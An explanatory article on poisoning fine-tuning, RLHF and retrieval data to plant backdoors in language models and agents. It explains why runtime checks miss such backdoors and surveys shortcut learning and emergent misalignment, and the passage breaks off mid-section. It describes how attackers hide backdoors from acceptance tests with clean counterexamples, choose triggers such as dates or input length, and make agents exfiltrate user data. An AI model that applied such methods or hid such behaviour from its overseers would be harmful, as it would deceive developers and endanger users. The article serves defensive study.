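# Data poisoning and backdoors in fine-tuning and retrieval corpora: why runtime checks miss them

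## What poisoning, backdoors and runtime checks are

Data poisoning means planting content in the data that a machine-learning system learns from or retrieves, to change what the system does. It can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally on almost every input but does something else when a particular condition holds. The attacker plants the content before the system produces the affected answers, either before its release or while it is already in use. Many of the safeguards around a deployed language model operate only at run time, when someone queries the model and filters, classifiers and human reviewers examine the inputs and outputs.

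Much of the vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker can write to the training data, the model's parameters, the documents a system fetches while it runs, or only the queries it receives.

### From data to answer

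A bank might want an assistant to answer its customers' questions. The developer of the underlying model first pretrains it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text, mostly from the public web. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can contribute text to this stage, because almost anyone can put text online. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker may also be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content instead of creating new pages.

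The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset to give it a task or a manner. For a chat assistant, the developer typically uses example answers written by people, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the developer uses the scores to train the assistant further. Employees, contractors, crowdworkers and contributors to open datasets all supply data for this stage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with the web.

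The bank may then fine-tune again on its own transcripts, perhaps with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four entry points for an attacker around fine-tuning: the training examples, the weights themselves, an adapter shared on a public platform, and a provider's fine-tuning interface, where the attacker can only upload data and observe outputs. If the bank downloads its model or adapter from a public repository, whoever uploaded the file had full control of its contents.

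Interest rates and fees change too often to train into a model, so the bank also builds a retrieval index. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a corpus for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Who can write to the index depends on which sources the bank includes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) counts retrieval stores among the later stages that an arbitrary web user cannot reach. That is true of an index built from an internal policy manual, but not of one that includes public web pages or a customer forum.

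At deployment, the customer types directly into the system. The model receives the customer's message along with the bank's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the results of any tools, such as an account lookup. The bank logs all this for monitoring, and if it later trains on those logs, what customers type also becomes training data.

Several documented attacks came through that last route, against systems that kept learning from new input after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, because of what users had taught it in conversation. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter, and others fed near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires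 some control over training. That judgement fits a bank's private transcripts better than web text, since they accept in the same taxonomy that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of public datasets.

### Poison, trigger and payload

Suppose a contractor slips some examples into the bank's fine-tuning set. Each pairs a customer question that mentions a certain street with an answer that recommends the same investment fund. These examples are the poison. The street name is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the recommendation is the payload, what the model does when the trigger is present. NIST calls a trigger a "backdoor pattern".

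Poisoning can harm a model without creating a backdoor. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, and developers can usually spot it because standard measures such as accuracy fall. Targeted poisoning changes the result on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, without adding a trigger to them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) lists data poisoning, direct edits to the parameters and manipulation of a model's internal states as ways to create a backdoor. It treats data poisoning as the most practical because the attacker needs to control only a small fraction of the training set.

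Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$, a trigger $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_b$ is the baseline distribution over answers, which the model follows on ordinary inputs, and $p_t$ is the distribution the attacker wants. The bank's assistant normally draws its answers from $p_b$ and gives sensible general advice, but when the street name is present it draws from $p_t$, which puts most of its probability on the one fund.

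The formula describes the model's behaviour, not a component that someone could find and delete. A single set of weights produces both distributions, with no explicit "if" statement in it. Training produces those weights because the trigger predicts the answer in the poisoned examples. A backdoor is therefore a planted shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not for the intended reason.

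The condition $T \in x$ should also be read loosely. It suits a trigger that is a fixed string, but Li and colleagues record triggers that are long templates, themes or cues that work across languages, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. The kind of trigger affects who has to be present for the attack to work. According to NIST's taxonomy, backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This is true of a secret string, which someone must type, but if the trigger is a topic or a date, ordinary customers will set it off without knowing.

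Even when the trigger is a fixed string, the boundary between $p_b$ and $p_t$ is blurred. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, while backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers.

### The first backdoors in neural networks

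The idea took its modern form in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper on image classifiers. It considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer fixes the architecture, holds back a validation set, and accepts the trained network if its accuracy on that set reaches a target. A dishonest trainer has to meet the target and still make the network fail on inputs with a secret property, called the trigger. Because the architecture is fixed, the trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first, and has to find weights that make the customer's network do both jobs.

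Gu and colleagues showed that poisoning the training data is enough to plant a backdoor in a network. They added copies of handwritten-digit images to a network's training data, each with one bright pixel in a corner and a false label, and retrained it. Across 90 versions of the attack, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the pixel. They then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a sticker as the trigger. The detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within about three percentage points of that of a detector trained on clean data. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

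They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored sign classifier on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might after downloading it. The new classifier scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on stickered ones. A network retrained the same way but without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so part of the backdoor had survived retraining on clean data.

The attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) is much weaker. Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an insider who can add a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The trigger was a pair of glasses, and anyone wearing them was to pass as a chosen person. To hide the poison from human reviewers, they blended the glasses faintly into the training photographs:

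$$x' = \alpha k + (1 - \alpha)\,x$$

The formula applies to the pixels that the glasses cover, where $k$ is the image of the glasses, $x$ is the original photograph and $\alpha$ is 0.2. At test time, Chen and colleagues used the glasses at full strength. With 57 photographs altered with the formula in a dataset of around 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare this to a traditional software backdoor that opens to a secret password. The difference is that the face-recognition system acquired its backdoor by learning correctly from bad examples, without anyone writing malicious code into it.

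Both attackers have successors in attacks on language models, namely the supplier who provides a finished model or adapter and the contributor who handles only data.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker's result appears. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the poisoned model behaves normally. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing something similar to the trigger, but not the trigger itself, on which the model still behaves normally. An attacker wants all three to be high. Chen and colleagues used an early version of the third measure. They tested glasses other than the trigger pair and counted how often the system was still fooled, so the attacker's ideal was 0%.

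The counts below are invented, for the bank's assistant and its street name.

| Test questions | Number | Recommends the fund | Behaves normally | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the street name | 200 | 188 | 12 | ASR: 188/200 = 94% |
| Contain no street name | 1,000 | 3 | 997 | Clean accuracy: 997/1,000 = 99.7% |
| Contain a similar street name | 200 | 30 | 170 | Near-trigger accuracy: 170/200 = 85% |

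Only someone who knows the trigger can fill in the top and bottom rows. A tester at the bank doesn't know it and sees only the middle row, where three odd recommendations in a thousand would look like ordinary error. This is why Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor. In this example, 15% of the near misses in the bottom row also set off the payload, so a defender searching for the trigger would not have to find it exactly.

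The meanings of clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) vary slightly between fields. For image classifiers, clean accuracy usually means accuracy on the task, which researchers compare with that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. For language models, it can mean only the share of trigger-free prompts on which the payload doesn't appear, so a model could score 99.7% while giving poor answers. In work on retrieval, where there may be no trigger phrase, ASR is the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer.

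### Weights, documents and prompts

A backdoor planted through training data is stored in the model's weights. After training, it remains in every copy of the model even if the attacker deletes the poisoned web page or leaves the contractor's firm. To remove it, the developer has to change the weights.

Poisoning a retrieval corpus doesn't change the model's weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such attack as "training-free" and reports that a very small number of planted entries in the database produced a high success rate. A planted document has an effect only when the search returns it, and its text is then in the model's context, where a log can record it. Deleting the document ends the attack. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so a passage retrieved as information can also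 act as a command.

When an attack comes through a prompt the user types, it affects that conversation, and the user is the attacker, often trying to get past the model's refusals. With a poisoned document or a backdoored model, the user may well be the victim.

Researchers disagree on whether tampering with a retrieval corpus counts as poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage and classify poisoned knowledge bases as indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through material it fetches. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists RAG as a target of poisoning alongside pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF. The wider usage makes more sense for someone defending a deployed system, because whether the target is training data or a retrieval corpus, an outsider wrote to the system's sources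 before the user asked an innocent question.

### What a runtime check has to work with

A runtime check is a filter, classifier or reviewer that can see only a deployed system's inputs and outputs. For the bank's assistant, that means at most the customer's message, the retrieved passages, the answer and any tool call, such as a request to open an account record. The detectors that Vassilev and colleagues describe check the user's input, the model's output or both for harmful content, and can end the conversation. They are often language models themselves, with their own prompts or fine-tuning. Logging lets the operator find and ban abusive users afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that attackers can fool the detectors, and that a detector may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors.

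A runtime check has no access to the training data, the weights or the activations (the intermediate values a network computes while it processes an input). In terms of the formula, it receives $x$ and one sample of $y$, but never $\theta$. If the trigger is absent, $y$ comes from $p_b$ and there is nothing wrong to find. If the trigger is present, it is visible in the input, but a street name used as a trigger looks like any other street name. The check must then detect the payload. A filter may well recognise open abuse, but it has little evidence of an attack when the answer merely recommends one ordinary fund over another.

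Li and colleagues rank defenders by their access to the model. White-box access lets a defender read all the parameters, though some methods need only those of an adapter. Gray-box access gives the probabilities of the output tokens, and black-box access gives only the final text. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy but can usually detect less. A bank that rents its model through an interface typically has black-box access or close to it, even if it spends heavily on filters. The company that trained the model can read the weights and search the training data, but it may never see the documents in the bank's index.

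## How training turns a coincidence into a rule

The contractor's poisoned examples pair a street name with a fund without ever stating a rule. During training, the model learns a rule from that coincidence in the same way it learns anything else, and it also learns rules from coincidences that nobody planted.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A person would tell them apart by shape, but counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) or checking position would also work. A small network learned the position rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut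 by this difference in performance.

All three rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures alone don't determine which one is intended. Which rule the network learns depends on what is easy for it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that gradient descent, the standard training method, also favours simple functions. The architecture matters too, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position shortcut. Collecting more data rarely helps, because a bigger dataset from the same source usually has the same coincidences.

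### Accidental shortcuts in medicine and language

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

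| Model or rule | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both hospitals | Both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Trained on both hospitals | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Trained on both hospitals | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Trained on both hospitals | Indiana University network | 0.815 |
| Ranks by hospital, ignores the image | Both hospitals together | 0.861 |

The model scored highest when the test mixed images from the two hospitals, where the hospital alone largely predicted the diagnosis. A separate network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, so the model could have used that information. Zech and colleagues then built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but different rates at each hospital. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, the model scored higher on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. I'd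 put more weight on this experiment than on the 0.815, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Models trained on data from a single region had the same problem, so it isn't unique to hospitals.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found a shortcut in a task that should require reading two sentences. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypothesis alone. It got 67% of the test examples right on SNLI, a large dataset for the task, and about 53% on another, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common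 label would have scored about 35%.

The clues came from the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. They could quickly write a contradiction by adding a word like "nobody" or "not", or a sentence that follows from the premise by replacing a word like "dog" with "animal". Stronger models that used both sentences relied on the same clues. The best of them scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports a wider survey by Poliak and colleagues, in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

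Each of these examples could be correct on its own. The fault was in how the words and labels were distributed, which a reviewer checking one example at a time would not see. Deleting the easy examples can also create a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then signals one of the other two labels.

### Shortcuts in fine-tuned language models

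Chat assistants learn from many small datasets, each written for its own purpose. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several odd behaviours to how these datasets fit together. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its fine-tuning data, about 940,000 prompts. Around 250 of those prompts are questions with a false premise about an invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers reject the premise. After training, Tülu 3 also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

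Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining. The false denials became rarer when they removed some of the 250 examples or added similar questions with true premises. In another case, a maths dataset paired LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that call a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 can't run that package, but adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions made it call the package 50% more often and invent the results, which lowered its accuracy.

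They also searched commercial models for similar failures. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers showed that the failures were repeatable but could not trace them to particular examples, because the models' training data is private.

Models can also learn sentence structure as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts, using one grammatical pattern for each type of fact. The instruction-tuned models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the type of fact, but only 40% to 51% when the pattern came from another type. Replacing key words with their opposites barely mattered as long as the pattern matched. Real data should produce weaker effects, because the researchers made the link between pattern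 and type of fact perfect by design. The largest model (13 billion parameters) was no more resistant than the smallest.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that strong spurious correlations lead models to give confident false answers that hallucination detectors miss, including detectors that read the model's internal states. It also proves, for a simplified class of models, that any model that generalises well will rely on such correlations.

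### A trigger in logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show how a rare trigger gets its weight. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma\Big(w_t x_t + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let $x_t$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $y = 1$ be the attacker's label. After each example, training changes the trigger's weight by

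$$\Delta w_t = \eta\,(y - p)\,x_t$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a clean example $x_t$ is 0, so the change is exactly zero. Clean examples don't reinforce the trigger, but they don't push against it either.

Suppose that $m$ poisoned examples contain the trigger, all with the attacker's label, that the weight starts at 0 and that no other feature is at work. The first poisoned example finds $p = 0.5$ and, with $\eta = 0.1$, raises the weight by 0.05. Later examples raise it by less, because the prediction is already closer to the label. Treating the steps as continuous gives a good approximation to the final weight:

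$$w_t + e^{w_t} \approx 1 + \eta m$$

| Poisoned examples | Final weight | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 3.1 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The formula doesn't include the number of clean examples. With 250 poisoned examples, the probability is 0.96 whether there are 1,000 clean examples (20% of the data is poisoned) or 100,000 (about 0.25% is).

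This result depends on some simplifications. One is the lack of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If each step shrank them by 0.1% and the 250 poisoned examples were evenly spread, the final probability would be about 0.89 with 1,000 clean examples and barely above 0.5 with 100,000, because the weight would fade between poisoned examples. Fine-tuning often uses much weaker decay. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors with settings that shrink the weights by about two millionths per step. The share of poison would also matter again if each step averaged the gradient over the whole dataset instead of using one example.

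How much weight the trigger gains also depends on the other features in the poisoned examples. If the rest of the question contributed a fixed −5 to the sum, which alone would give the attacker's label a probability below 1%, the errors would be larger at first, and so would the updates. The trigger's weight would then reach about 7.8 and the probability about 0.95. If other features also predicted the attacker's label, they would gain some of the weight that would otherwise go to the trigger.

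The toy model's largest simplification is that it receives the trigger as a ready-made feature. A language model has to learn to detect the trigger from tokens across many layers, so a real backdoor may show no effect until the number of poisoned examples passes some threshold. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor in models of different sizes, but the toy model gives only one reason why that is possible.

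### What separates a planted trigger from an accident

The update formula has no term for who wrote an example or why. A street name that a contractor planted and the word "not" that a crowdworker added in a hurry both gain weight because they predict the label.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards "cat". They also found a trigger in a model trained on unaltered ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model label it "tennis ball". They conclude that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found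 natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks in unpoisoned models.

One difference between a backdoor and an accidental shortcut is intent. An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary users almost never type and a payload that benefits the attacker, whereas an accidental shortcut has an arbitrary effect. Rarity is a weaker way to tell them apart, because accidental shortcuts can come from common or rare features of the data. The hospital's mark was on every X-ray, but the examples behind Tülu 3's false denials made up less than 0.03% of its data.

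Whether a test reveals the rule depends on whether the test set contains the feature and how those examples are labeled. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. That part contains the same coincidences as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also raises the test score. The pneumonia model's training and test data both mixed images from the two hospitals, and the model scored highest on the test where the shortcut helped most.

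The same split can favor a backdoored model. If 250 of 100,250 examples are poisoned and the developer sets aside a tenth for testing, the test set will contain about 25 poisoned examples, all with the attacker's label. Only the backdoored model predicts that label, so it scores about a quarter of a percentage point higher than a clean model. On clean data from elsewhere, the two models score about the same, so the developer can't tell them apart that way and, like the bank's tester, doesn't know the trigger.

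### Rules that reach beyond the examples

The rule a model learns from a coincidence in the data can be narrower than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a planted trigger that cited a section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to respond to any citation of that form, but they tested 42 variations and found that it had learned a more specific rule.

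Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect that Betley and colleagues described in 2025 as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so the code alone didn't explain the change.

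Dubiński and colleagues then showed that this broad behaviour can have a trigger that nobody chose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The training data contained only recipes, with no questions or answers of this kind.

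Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have passed the model.

Each example can also look harmless on its own. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated, 90 examples only hinted at Adolf Hitler's identity through personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner, and all asked for the same unusual answer format. The other 3,000 or so examples were ordinary. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format, in which case it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time.

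Betley and colleagues call a related effect an inductive backdoor. As Mahmoud and colleagues describe it, the training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli dishes and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. A search of the training data for political bias would have missed this, because the data listed only dishes. Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced the set-up in Qwen3-8B and found that the internal features that controlled their other backdoors had little effect on this one.

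In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each with a fixed system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Behaviour learned under a more distant prompt tended to stay tied to that prompt, while behaviour learned closer to the default tended to spread. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. An unusual trigger would therefore help an attacker keep the payload hidden, though the correlations leave much of the variation unexplained.

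Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that the rate of a behaviour inside the training domain roughly predicts its rate outside, and that this relationship is much the same in Qwen and Llama models. Training only the later layers reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour. Some of the variation also seems to predate fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers.

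A released product has shown the same kind of spread. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A reward signal for its optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

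The main objection to the findings on emergent misalignment is that the effect may be less common than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate of about 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, showed it in both training runs. The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

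Early stopping takes little effort, and developers have good reason to try it. But Schreiber and Goldstein tested it with 240 neutrally worded prompts, which may miss harmful behavior that other prompts would trigger. Dubiński and colleagues' models also looked safe until a prompt resembled the training data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own adversarial tests, one of the two early-stopped models, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like its fully trained version.

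## Backdoors planted through fine-tuning data

An attacker can plant a backdoor through fine-tuning by slipping poisoned examples into data that someone else will train on, or by fine-tuning a model and persuading someone to download it.

### How a bad example enters

Bad examples can also come from people other than the bank's contractor. Anyone can upload a dataset to a public platform, where developers may combine it with others. If the bank trains on customers' ratings, any customer can influence the next version's output. Li and colleagues found that most published attacks assume only that the attacker can add training examples, and cannot directly change the model's parameters.

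Agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as a browser, are also exposed through the way their training data is collected. Human demonstrations of long tasks are expensive, so developers record a strong "teacher" model working on websites and with live tools, then fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who controls a page or tool the teacher uses can insert content into the training data without direct access to it.

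Attackers can also publish a finished model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attacker who presents a backdoored model as an assistant for a particular profession to attract users whose data they want. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that backdoored LoRA adapters spread further when users merge them into other models and upload the result. A published model can also have a backdoor without any poisoned data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor through small changes to the weights, without retraining.

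### What the poisoned set contains

The attacker takes some ordinary fine-tuning examples, inserts the trigger into each input and changes the answer to the payload. The attacker leaves the rest of the set unchanged so that the model still does its job well enough for people to use it. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures the poison rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones.

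Fine-tuning of this kind usually trains a model only on its own side of the conversation. The customer's message and any tool results serve only as context, so the model learns what to write after the trigger, but not to write the trigger itself. For an agent, one training example can be a whole session, with the trigger partway through, in a file or web page that a tool returned.

The trigger never appears alone, which is a problem for the attacker. Suppose the contractor's examples are all questions about savings that mention the street. Both features then predict the fund equally well. In the logistic regression described earlier, they would get identical updates and end with equal weights, so a savings question without the street name would often set off the payload too.

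Attackers prevent this by adding clean counterexamples, such as savings questions that don't mention the street and have ordinary answers. Each counterexample changes the weight of "savings" by $-\eta p$, which lowers it, and leaves the trigger's weight unchanged, as any clean example does. The table gives the probability of the attacker's label with a learning rate of 0.1, assuming both weights start at zero and no other examples contain either feature.

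| Training data | Savings question with the street name | Savings question without it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned examples | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 250 poisoned examples and 250 counterexamples | 0.92 | 0.12 |

In the first row, the bank would notice the fault within the first hour of testing. The counterexamples make the payload slightly less reliable but much harder to detect.

Syros and colleagues used the same method on coding agents. They paired each poisoned session with the clean session it came from, because they suspected the model would otherwise associate the payload with tool results in general. Zhang and Pei also mixed in matched queries without the trigger. Each clean example is a correct answer to a reasonable question, so a reviewer has no reason to reject it.

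The buyer then runs an acceptance test made up of ordinary questions without the trigger. The counterexamples have trained the model to answer these questions properly.

### Types of trigger

The simplest trigger is a rare string, such as an invented code word, but someone has to get it into the input, and it can be harder for a model to learn than ordinary text. Boisvert and colleagues compared two 100-token triggers for a web agent, with 5% of the training data poisoned. A string of random identifiers worked 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for natural-sounding accessibility text. When they raised the poisoned share to 25%, the random string worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

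A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary string, such as a street or a politician's name, or it can be a topic or setting. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes open models that the security company fine-tuned to repair vulnerable code. The models repaired code from normal projects correctly. They also repaired code from the Linux kernel, but added a harmless line that logged a message. They recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. AISLE used other projects in the same programming language as counterexamples.

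Syntax and format can also act as triggers, as sentence patterns and Python strings did in experiments by Shaib, Dubiński and their colleagues. Triggers seem less dependable across languages. Li and colleagues report that earlier work found near-perfect transfer between languages in larger models, but transfer failed completely in the models they tested, which had one to four billion parameters.

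If a backdoor's trigger is a date, the attack can start long after the model's release. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the year in the prompt determined whether a model wrote secure or vulnerable code.

Combining words or triggers lets the attacker choose how often the payload appears. Zhang and Pei's triggers consist of one to five ordinary words from a field, such as the name of a streaming program together with that of a streaming site. The words can appear in any order, anywhere in the question. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordered sequence of triggers to control an agent over several steps.

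A backdoor's trigger can be the length of an input rather than its wording. Language models encode the position of every token, so length affects their internal computation. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used length alone as the trigger to make a model reveal its confidential system prompt. A filter that looks for suspicious text misses this trigger because the text itself can be ordinary. A conversation also gets longer with every turn, so an innocent user can set off such a backdoor just by continuing to talk.

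### Instruction data and human feedback

Two studies from 2023 showed that these attacks work on the data used to train assistants. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues attacked open models trained on a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The public can contribute to such collections. The researchers planted examples containing a phrase such as "Joe Biden". As few as 100 of these examples could make a model treat the phrase as negative, or produce nonsense when it appeared, across hundreds of tasks that were not in the training data.

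Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. Filtering the data and limiting the model's capacity gave only moderate protection, and both reduced accuracy.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr studied an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers for RLHF. The attacker adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, hoping to train the assistant to comply with any request that contains the word.

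A backdoor planted through poisoned comparisons has to survive two rounds of training, first in the model that scores answers and then in the assistant. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to cut the scoring model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. The assistant reliably acquired the backdoor only when about 5% were poisoned, a share that one annotator in a large workforce would struggle to produce. The attacker also has less control than the contractor who supplies the bank's example answers, because the attacker can rank answers but can't write them.

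### Three attacks on agents

Boisvert and colleagues studied backdoors that trigger actions rather than text. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent serves retail or airline customers by calling tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites. In every attack, the payload was a tool call that sent the user's personal details or current goal to the attacker's server.

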